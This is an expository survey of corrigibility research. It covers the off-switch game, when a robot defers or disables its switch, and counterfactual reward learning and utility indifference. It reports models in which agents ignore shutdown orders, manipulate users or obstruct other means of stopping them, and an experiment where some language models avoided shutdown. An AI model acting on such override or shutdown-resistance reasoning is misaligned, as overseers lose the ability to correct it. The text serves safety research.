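Simulated players that simply maximised reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. These simulated players also predicted people's individual actions badly. The most useful simulated player combined planning with imitation of five people recorded building houses. With that player, the trained assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the player's own building actions from 245 to 179.

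Real participants rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that helper. It also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The study is good evidence that direct learning can work with a vast number of possible goals, at least when each goal is a definite arrangement of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models for future work, but they expect that an assistant trained this way over whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

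They also tried a small change to the shared reward, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This made training easier but brought back an incentive to get in the human's way. In a footnote, they warn that the change could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

If the designers get the learning process wrong, they will want to change it after release. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must do much of the work rigorously beforehand. Even a process that learns the reward by asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent".

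Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent is a direct learner that plans as if its learning process will never change. It then has no incentive to prevent a change, and if the learning causes trouble, the user can switch to a process that always returns the current reward function. This gives the user a second way to correct the agent. But for the same reason, the agent has no incentive to protect the user's ability to switch.

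## When a learner stops listening

A direct learner asks its user questions because the answers might change what it does. An order to stop should also change what it does, because the order is evidence that its plan was bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this gives an agent enough reason to leave its off switch alone.

### Act, switch off or ask

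A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, and aims to do as well as possible for the human. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. This is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

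A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action only if $U$ is not negative, so waiting is worth $\max(U,0)$. Without the human, the robot can expect $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$ at best. The gain from deferring is therefore

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This gain is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0. The gain is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It is a value of information, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is above or below zero.

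*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant that doesn't know whether its user would want an expensive hotel. If the hotel's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking it outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure the user would want the hotel, and booking is worth 40 on average and asking first 40.5.

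Waiting can be better than both acting and switching off only if the human's decision depends on $U$. If lightning operated the switch, waiting would be worth a weighted average of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0, which can't be more than the larger of the two.

The theorem also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real agents will meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. An agent that suspects its own updating could go wrong may also rationally refuse such information. A capable agent would have grounds for that suspicion, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

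### A human who makes mistakes

The next example uses made-up numbers. An action is worth +3 with probability $q$ and −2 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case. The robot's expected values are

$$\text{act: } 3q-2(1-q)=5q-2,$$

$$\text{defer: } 3q(1-e)-2(1-q)e=3q-e(q+2).$$

Acting beats switching off when $q$ is above 0.4. In that range, deferring beats acting when

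$$2(1-q)>e(q+2).$$

| Probability $q$ that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Gain | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.02 | 0.7% |

The surer the robot is that the action is good, the less human error it tolerates. Learning can lower this tolerance very quickly. Suppose the human is wrong 10% of the time and the robot starts at $q=0.5$. Deferring is worth 1.25 and acting 0.5, so it defers. If the human approves, Bayes' rule raises $q$ to 0.9. The next time the action comes up, acting is worth 2.5 and deferring 2.41. A robot that considers one decision at a time will therefore defer once, and after that it would give up as much as 0.09 in expected value to disable the switch.

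If this robot heard an order to stop, $q$ would fall back to 0.5. Acting would still be worth 0.5, so the robot would carry on. Neth uses a similar case to distinguish deferring from learning. Hearing an order never makes an ideal reasoner worse off, but deferring means giving up the freedom to ignore the order. A robot that plans further ahead might want to hear the order as evidence for later decisions and still want to be able to override it. In the hotel example, the assistant that is 90% sure stops deferring once more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading. A confident enough assistant will book without asking, however rare misleading answers are.

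Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability $\pi(U)=1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring is

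$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how fast the chance of permission rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss to the extent that the robot is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad. As the robot learns, $\sigma^2$ shrinks towards zero, and if the human is fallible, only the loss remains. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

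Designers could try to keep the robot unsure, perhaps by making it trust its evidence less than it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that such a robot is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

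### When ignoring an order helps

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) question whether a robot should obey mistaken orders. Their example is a self-driving car that should let its owner take over in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the human prefers. If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, robots obeyed less as they learned, until they followed only the orders that were right.

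On this view, the robot that overrides its human at $q=0.9$ benefits the human by 0.09 per decision. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such behaviour is desirable or a flaw, citing Milli and colleagues for the first view and Ryan Carey for the second.

The defence works only if the robot's beliefs are sound. Suppose the robot holds $q=0.9$, but actions of this kind are good only 30% of the time. Acting is then worth −0.5 on average and deferring 0.67, so each override leaves the human 1.17 worse off. Designers who see more than about a 7% chance of an error this large should prefer a robot that obeys. This problem arises when the robot's prior leaves out the designers' doubt, because including it would bring $q$ below 0.86 and the robot would defer.

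Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of the game. Designers couldn't specify the right reward function, so they were supposed to be able to rely on the robot's deference instead. But if people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify. The stakes are higher when an action can't be undone, as in Neth's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

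In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still learned to outperform a robot that always obeyed. The researchers recommend including too many features rather than too few, and starting with a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, robots with missing features did better than they did without the check.

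### Errors outside the agent's doubts

Such a check can't catch every error. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a robot that doesn't know whether a parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth $2-52\theta$. In one robot out of ten, a programmer got a sign wrong, so the robot values the risky action at $2+52\theta$.

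The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. Nothing the human could tell it about $\theta$ would change its choice, so the human's advice has no value to it. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty, $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human never gains more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

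Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and ignores the instruction to do so. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can stop every faulty robot, and the average is 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the state in which shutdown is possible, the faulty robot does so, and the average is negative again.

Carey also describes a robot that would pass the trial period even though it represents a better action and a worse one as the same action. It sees the human choose that action every time, so its predictions look perfect. After the trial, it always performs the worse one. If the better one was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

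Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about utility doesn't make an agent correctable. They imagine an agent meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to be able to stop any alarming behaviour by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off, because then it could no longer drug anyone. It is unsure which drug works best, whereas the programmers want to change the rule that made satisfaction its goal, so their objection doesn't resolve anything the agent is unsure about.

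This seems to be the most serious objection to relying on uncertainty, because it applies even when people give no mistaken orders. Carey grants that the theorems hold if the prior and the reward function are correct, but people need a shutdown button precisely for when other safeguards have failed. Carey's preferred solution is a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for people to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward function or prior is wrong. Carey considers this feasible but does not provide a design.

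### What the human does not know

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption. The human is still rational and the assistant still shares the human's payoff, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

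| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 agrees, and the overall average is 1. The best plan is to run the older code without asking and to ask only about the newer code. This raises the average to 1.75, because users with version 1.0 no longer veto code that would have worked. The assistant bypasses its user even though neither has made a mistake and both want the same thing.

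Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't. If the human knows nothing useful that the assistant doesn't, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one of its two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Because it then asks only when it has the other kind, the user can infer from a question which kind of code it has.

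Letting the assistant send short messages can also make it defer less. But if it can report everything it has seen, at least one of the best plans has it defer every time, which is a reason to make informing the human a separate requirement. The assistant's knowledge of the human matters too. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should, but one of their conditions is that the agent knows what the human has observed. The file-deleting assistant doesn't meet this condition.

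Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so people may have reason to object even to the best plan, which by definition gives the human the highest payoff. If the function does leave something out, the assistant may be avoiding oversight in exactly the cases where people would have wanted to step in.

### People who cannot decide

The original game also leaves out how the robot learns about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts it as a game in which chance determines how rational the human is, but the robot still doesn't learn from the human's choices. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. The human first sends a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot uses them to estimate the human's utility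 function, with a margin of uncertainty, and then proposes something new. It can carry out the proposal, drop it or let the human decide.

The main results match those of the original game. If the human chooses without error, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if its uncertainty outweighs the errors. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 utility functions, with 30 noisy choices from each. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, but robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes deferred.

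If sending a message reduces the payoff, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfect human. In the example with payoffs of +3 and −2, a robot at $q=0.99$ would not ask a perfect human a question that reduced the payoff by more than 0.02. Designers who penalise an assistant for bothering its user may therefore be teaching it to avoid supervision.

People may also be unable to rank two options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that developers usually train language models on forced choices between two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose at random and choose differently next time. The robot will treat this as error, and the more error it expects, the less reason it has to defer. Benavoli and colleagues argue that robots should allow for people who can't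 rank the options.

The same paper also considers explicit orders to shut down, citing an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews in detail. Thirteen language models worked on a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a team at DeepMind, the three models tested stopped resisting when the instructions either explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown.

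Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence of resistance to clear orders that come with reasons. That seems fair, and it loosely fits the off-switch game, in which an ambiguous order is poor evidence of what the user wants. But nobody designed these models to keep explicit probabilities over their users' preferences, so the experiment doesn't test the theorems.

Benavoli and colleagues propose making shutdown reliable by giving a shutdown order absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. A robot built this way would stop when told to, however sure it was that the human was wrong, because its obedience would come from the ranking and not from doubt about the task. The authors acknowledge that this ranking would be hard for a robot to learn from data about people's preferences.

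## Learning from the feedback people would have given

A direct learner depends on its designers' model of how people's words relate to their wishes. Another construction doesn't need that model. It determines the reward from counterfactual feedback, which is the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless default policy. The agent can't change that feedback, because it belongs to events that never happened.

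### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. Designers could give a new agent any of three instructions:

- *Maximise the reward that was in this envelope an hour ago.* The agent can only find out what it was, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.
- *Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour.* The agent can write its own, so the process is riggable.
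- *Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on.* The agent can still write a message, but the message tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there. The process is uninfluenceable again.

The third instruction works for any learning process $\rho$. The designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, and in each environment $\mu$ the new process gives a reward function $R$ the probability

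$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

The sum runs over every history $h_n$ that the default policy could produce in $\mu$. It averages what the original process would have learned from each history, weighted by how likely that history is. The agent's real actions don't appear in the sum. They matter only because they help the agent work out which environment it is in, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires.

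Suppose the default policy for the child seeking a parent's career advice is to ask the mother. If she would say "banker", banking is the right career whichever parent the child actually asks. The father's answer is useful only if it helps the child predict the mother's.

### What an identity check is worth

Armstrong and O'Rourke's wristband robot gives every visitor a wristband at the door so that it can earn more at the bar. Doing this is worth 99/100 per visitor, compared with 149/300 for going by appearances. The robot wouldn't ask for identification even if asking were free, because it could only discover that some visitors shouldn't have a wristband.

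In the counterfactual version, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call the policy counterfactual, the robot earns 1 for serving a visitor who *would have had* a wristband if it had always asked for identification, and loses 1 for serving anyone else. This default policy is a bad one, worth −1 under the original reward, since it bothers every visitor and then serves drinks at random, but the robot never has to follow it. Under that policy a visitor gets a wristband exactly when they are old enough, and nothing the robot does at the door changes anyone's age. So the robot gives wristbands, and later drinks, to the people it believes are old enough.

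It also has a reason to find out who they are. The following figures are not in the paper but follow from its payoffs. For a visitor who looks old enough, the robot expects 1/3 if it goes by appearances, and 2/3 minus the penalty for asking if it asks for identification. For a visitor who looks too young, it expects 0 if it goes by appearances, and 1/3 minus the penalty if it asks. The robot would therefore ask if the penalty for asking were less than 1/3, but the actual penalty is 1, so it doesn't. With a corrective reward between its two jobs, it would ask only if the penalty for asking were less than 1/300, the amount it risks losing at the door. Both methods stop the robot from handing out false wristbands, but only the counterfactual one gives it much reason to check visitors' ages.

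### Parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the agent's start and the mother two squares east. Money is just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career a probability of one half.

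The default policy is to walk east three times, which takes the agent to the mother, so the right career is whatever she would say. The standard agent learns from whichever parent it asks first, and the counterfactual agent uses the construction above. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each agent in each setup.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
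|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations, equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

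In the first setup, the standard agent can foresee the mother's answer, but its rule treats banking as uncertain until she answers, so it wastes four extra steps asking her. In the second, it can foresee that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither and takes the money, half of which counts while the question is unanswered. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, and half the time he contradicts the mother.

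The earlier split between information and steering explains the first two results. An answer that the agent can foresee carries no information, so any gain or loss from hearing it comes from steering. Hearing "banker" at the start would raise the agent's prospects from 4.9 to 9.9, so the agent would walk to hear it. Hearing "doctor" would lower them from 4.9 to 0.9, so the agent would give up as much as 4 to avoid hearing it.

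A motive to manipulate can therefore remove the motive to ask. A small variant of the published setup shows this better than the original, where the question the agent avoids would have told it nothing. Suppose the parents always agree and there is a 40% chance that they would say "banker". Asking the father and following his advice is worth 4.3. Going straight for the money is worth only 3.9, but the standard agent values it at 4.9, so it doesn't ask. The counterfactual design removes the motive to manipulate and restores the motive to ask, because the father's answer reveals what the mother would say.

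The third result depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer had been correct, the standard agent would have earned the full 5.2. The researchers also built the possible beliefs into the agents and gave the counterfactual agent the right way to predict the mother's answer. So the experiments show what follows from each learning rule, but not whether an agent could predict real people's hypothetical feedback.

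### Worse by every standard

In the first setup, going straight to the money earns 0.4 more reward than visiting the mother first, whether banking or medicine is right. The standard agent still visits her first. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might learn.

Under an unriggable process, the best policy never does this, because the average reward function is the same for every policy, and a policy that does better under each reward function also does better under their average.

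By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if designers could relabel its reward functions so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling changes the rewards that the functions assign but keeps the rule by which the agent learns the functions, and it must turn a mixture of two functions into the same mixture of their replacements.

The proof constructs such a case. If a process is riggable, there must be a point at which two actions, $a$ and $a'$, lead on average to different reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. Relabel them so that they pay as follows, and let every other action pay 0:

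| | Paid under $R_1$ | Paid under $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Take $a$, which teaches $R_1$ | 1 | −1 |
| Take $a'$, which teaches $R_2$ | 2 | 0 |

Action $a'$ gives 1 more reward than $a$ in both columns. But an agent that takes $a$ learns $R_1$ and gets 1, while an agent that takes $a'$ learns $R_2$ and gets 0, so the agent takes $a$. The theorem shows that nothing in the learning rule prevents a riggable process from wasting reward, though it doesn't show that every riggable process does so with the reward values it actually has.

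### Corrections that no longer count

The construction also resists subtler tricks. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, tests a version of it against the kind of scheme that led a compensated agent to build an arm for its own shutdown button. In his example, an agent holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning, and people will later choose its utility, $u$ or $v$, with equal probability. If the ticket wins, the agent can use the money to raise the chosen utility to 1. If it loses, $u$ is worth 0 and $v$ is worth 0.5. An agent that does not interfere with the choice expects 0.1 if people choose $u$ and 0.55 if they choose $v$, for an average of 0.325.

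The agent could instead arrange for people to choose $u$ exactly when the ticket wins. If compensation raised the value of $v$ to match that of $u$, this scheme would be worth 1. The counterfactual agent values it at 0.3, because it scores each outcome by the utility people would have chosen if left alone. In half of the wins, people would have chosen $v$, but the agent's later self would spend the money on $u$.

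But Armstrong adds that this agent has "no particular desire to keep the mechanism" by which people set its utility. It only wants to learn what they would have chosen. Everitt and colleagues' Claim 5 is similar. Under the same three assumptions they make for current-reward agents, the only instrumental goal a counterfactual agent can have for its implemented reward function is to make that function more informative about the hypothetical one. Their diagram has two copies of most variables, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the default policy. The reward depends on the real states and the hypothetical reward parameters, so real feedback can affect the reward only by informing the agent's choices.

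The agent therefore has a motive to ask only while it can't predict the answer. In the first two setups on the grid, the counterfactual agent asks nobody and would give up nothing to keep either parent within reach. In the third it does ask, but its motive is weak. It expects 5.0 if it asks the mother and 4.9 if it goes straight for the money, so it would stop asking if she stood one square farther away.

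A direct learner loses interest in its user in much the same way as a counterfactual agent, but the two treat unexpected corrections differently. If a direct learner does something that horrifies its user, it treats the reaction as evidence about what the user wants. A counterfactual agent treats the reaction as evidence only about what the user would have said if the agent had followed the default policy and the user had seen nothing horrifying. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may therefore ignore a real update. *Simplified explanation of stratification* describes the same problem: if people want to change an AI's utility only because they see it behaving badly, the construction doesn't let them.

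This is a serious drawback. One reason to keep a person involved was so they could correct the reward when the agent discovered an exploit. An agent that follows a harmless default discovers no exploits, so nobody would have made that correction.

In return, the designers don't have to specify the likelihood, which is the hardest part of direct learning. Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent can learn from experience how to predict people's feedback if that feedback arises in the same stable way in both courses of events. Such an agent brings diamonds to anyone who would have asked for them, including the user who wants rocks but always says the opposite.

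### Choosing the default

The default policy determines what counts as right, so a poor choice can make the whole design fail. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that does nothing never meets the user, so its parameters stay wrong. A counterfactual agent with this default would gather rocks, even though doing nothing seems the safest default. Everitt and colleagues use a default policy that goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user sets the parameters can then predict that the user would have told it to gather diamonds, and it gathers them without a visit.

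Shutdown buttons raise the same difficulty. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people would probably never shut down an AI that did nothing. Even if some would, the commenter added, the AI would have to work out whether its own users are impatient enough to switch off an idle machine. It would shut down if they were, and would sometimes ignore a real order to shut down if they weren't. Armstrong agreed with this description.

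The default can also be a policy that nobody would want an agent to carry out. *Simplified explanation of stratification* gives the example of a policy that takes people apart to learn their preferences. If those preferences would clearly include not being taken apart, the agent does not do it and tries to deduce the rest. This is reassuring only if the agent predicts correctly, and feedback obtained under such treatment may not be worth following.

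People's preferences also change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines an objective that judges each moment by the preferences people would have had by then if the system had done nothing. This allows for natural changes of mind, but a system with this objective would not aim to help people improve their preferences any further, which may be the whole purpose of a tutor or therapy chatbot.

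It also does not rule out harmful influence. In one of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Left alone, he never tries it and keeps the ambition. An assistant that judges by the preferences he would have had without its influence will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Another option is to imagine consulting a person about each decision the agent is about to make. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, a system that needs feedback consults a person with a very small probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. This could catch an exploit that nobody had foreseen, if the system predicts that the person would object.

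The post gives two reasons for not letting the probability fall to zero: the overseers need practice, and a weak system needs examples to learn from. These are the designers' reasons, and a system that predicts well need not share them. The post also notes that the arrangement doesn't remove any motive a system may have to cut people out.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a related design, a question-answering system that is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain by manipulating readers. In one experiment, such a system learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors respond to forecasts. Its error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. A company that would have earned 6 with no published forecast earns 7.8 once investors have read a forecast of 6. Similarly, an agent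 may perfectly predict what people would have said without it and still be wrong about the people who now live with it.

### Giving people live control

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the policy counterfactual is not useful if people are meant to control the agent in the actual world. The robot at the bar no longer obeys the wristbands and treats them only as evidence of age. Their causal counterfactual is meant to restore that control.

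The method ties the reward to events that the agent can't influence and usually can't observe. In the robot's case, these events involve the one visitor in a hundred whom a human checks. A drink earns 1 if the visitor is old enough and a human has checked them, and loses 1 if the visitor is too young and a human has checked them. Otherwise it counts for nothing. The robot rarely knows whether there was a check, but it can draw conclusions from the wristband:

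- A visitor with a wristband can't be both too young and checked, because the human would have removed the wristband. Serving this visitor may gain something and can't lose anything.
- A visitor without a wristband can't be both old enough and checked, because the human would have supplied one. Serving this visitor may lose something and can't gain anything.

So the robot serves exactly the people who wear wristbands. It still has no reason to hand out false ones, because they don't change anyone's age or whom the human checks. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove more generally that once nothing the agent does can alter the event people use for control, the agent pursues the reward they attached to that event. The method requires that the agent can never be sure that the rewarded events have not occurred. If the robot knew that there had been no check, it wouldn't care whom it served.

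They don't discuss whether this robot wants to learn anything, but their payoffs settle the question. For a visitor who looks old enough, the expected reward at the bar is 2/300 whatever the robot does at the door, and for one who looks too young it is 1/300. Identification can't improve either figure, so the robot would pay for it only to avoid a penalty at the door:

| Reward at the bar | Who gets a wristband | Who gets a drink | Highest price the robot would pay to check identification |
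|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everyone | Wristband wearers | Would not check even for free |
| With a corrective reward | Those who look old enough | Wristband wearers | 1/300 |
| Policy counterfactual | Those who look old enough | Those it believes are old enough | 1/3 |
| Causal counterfactual | Those who look old enough | Wristband wearers | 1/300 |

In this example, each honest robot either obeys the wristbands or has a strong reason to learn who is old enough, but not both.

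The conflict is sharper when people want to change the learning process itself. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. They give no proof, but the reason is easy to reconstruct. People modify a process because of what they see the agent do, so different policies lead to different modifications, and usually to different average rewards. Designers could apply the counterfactual construction to the modifications too, but then only the modifications people would have made under the default policy would count. A real modification would again be only evidence of what those would have been.

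It would help if designers could let the reward change when people change their minds by learning from the agent, but not when the agent manipulates them into it. *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggests that this may be fundamentally hard, because a causal diagram alone probably can't distinguish the two cases. In both, the agent acts, people change their minds, and the reward changes. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy for people to modify while the agent runs.

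## Repairs that give indifferent agents a reason to stay correctable

An indifferent agent doesn't resist correction, but it also won't give up even 0.01 of its reward to keep its machines stoppable. Several later designs try to restore some of the useful motives that indifference removes. They keep the indifference but change which consequences of a correction count when the agent compares its plans.

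### Setting the button from outside

The agent that built an arm to press its own shutdown button was maximising the normal utility it expected *given that nobody presses the button*. It gained by making sure the button stayed unpressed only after good news. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, analyses a rule now known as causal indifference, which replaces this condition with an imagined intervention. The agent scores each plan as if something outside the situation had held the button up, and again as if something had pushed it down. It then maximises

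$$q\,\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{no press})]+(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{press})].$$

As before, $U_N$ is the normal utility and $U_S$ the correction utility. The designers choose the weight $q$, and "do" marks something an intervention sets rather than something the agent merely observes. Taylor imagines a hidden mechanism that very rarely jams the button and just as rarely presses it. The agent earns utility only when this mechanism acts.

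In the coin example, the agent gets a normal utility of 10 after heads and 0 after tails. If something is holding the button up, the arm can't press it, so building the arm is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5$ in the first term, the same as just watching. The arm doesn't change the second term either, so the agent has no reason to build it.

Giving normal utility a fixed weight $q$ and correction utility a fixed weight $1-q$ restores the agent's motive to prepare for a correction. In the construction project, machines that obey the button give a normal utility of 10 and a correction utility of 0, while machines that ignore it give 10.01 and −1,000. With $q=0.5$, obedient machines are worth 5 and disobedient ones about −495. The agent gains nothing by keeping people away from the button, because doing so doesn't change the weights. The designers have to give shutdown enough weight, since if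 $1-q$ is one in a million, the agent builds disobedient machines for the extra 0.01.

Part of the motive to learn also returns. Suppose the instruction tells the agent whether to pursue $v$ or $w$, with the payoffs from Armstrong's graph and a weight of one half on each. If the agent receives the instruction before it acts, its expected payoff is $(1+3)/2=2$. If it doesn't, the best it can expect is 0.5. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 to make sure it receives the instruction, the same amount that an honest answer was worth to the agent that was unsure of its goal. Forging the instruction is worth nothing to the agent, because something else has already set the instruction in the cases that count toward its decision. The earlier argument that no schedule of payments could separate the motive to learn from the motive to forge assumed that a forgery works as well as an honest answer.

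However, the agent learns only which instruction it received, not whether the person was right to give it. It has a reason to maintain whatever comes after the imagined intervention, such as the wire from the button to its controls and the machines' ability to halt. That reason does not extend to what comes before the intervention, including the person's access to the button and understanding of the situation.

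Carey and Everitt reach a similar conclusion. They prove that causal indifference can produce an agent that shuts down properly, assuming only that some course of action leaves shutdown possible, a weaker condition than the original compensation method requires. But they still have to assume that people will ask for a shutdown whenever they need one. In their counterexample, manipulating a person helps the agent with its task and sometimes stops the person from requesting a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, who ends up with an average utility of −1/4, compared with 0 from an immediate shutdown.

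### Bad bets and jammed buttons

Taylor describes two further failures. The agent plans as if the button's position were unrelated to whether anyone wants to press it, so it will accept bets that make sense only if that were true. For example, suppose a person always presses the button after tails and never after heads. Someone offers the agent a bet that pays 5 if the button and the coin disagree and costs 3 if they agree. In the cases the agent counts, they agree half the time, so it values the bet at +1. In practice they almost always agree, and the agent loses 3.

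The other failure is more worrying, because the agent leaves the button alone but has a reason to obstruct every other way of stopping it. The first term covers cases where the button has jammed, including some where people have tried to press it. Those people might then turn to other means, such as bombs. If there is a 20% chance of this and it would reduce the agent's normal utility from 10 to 0, the agent would give up as much as 2 units of normal utility to prevent it, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically.

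Designers could ask people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considered this brittle and unrealistic. Both problems arise because the agent ignores almost everything that is likely to happen. Taylor was unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid this.

### Ignoring effects along chosen paths

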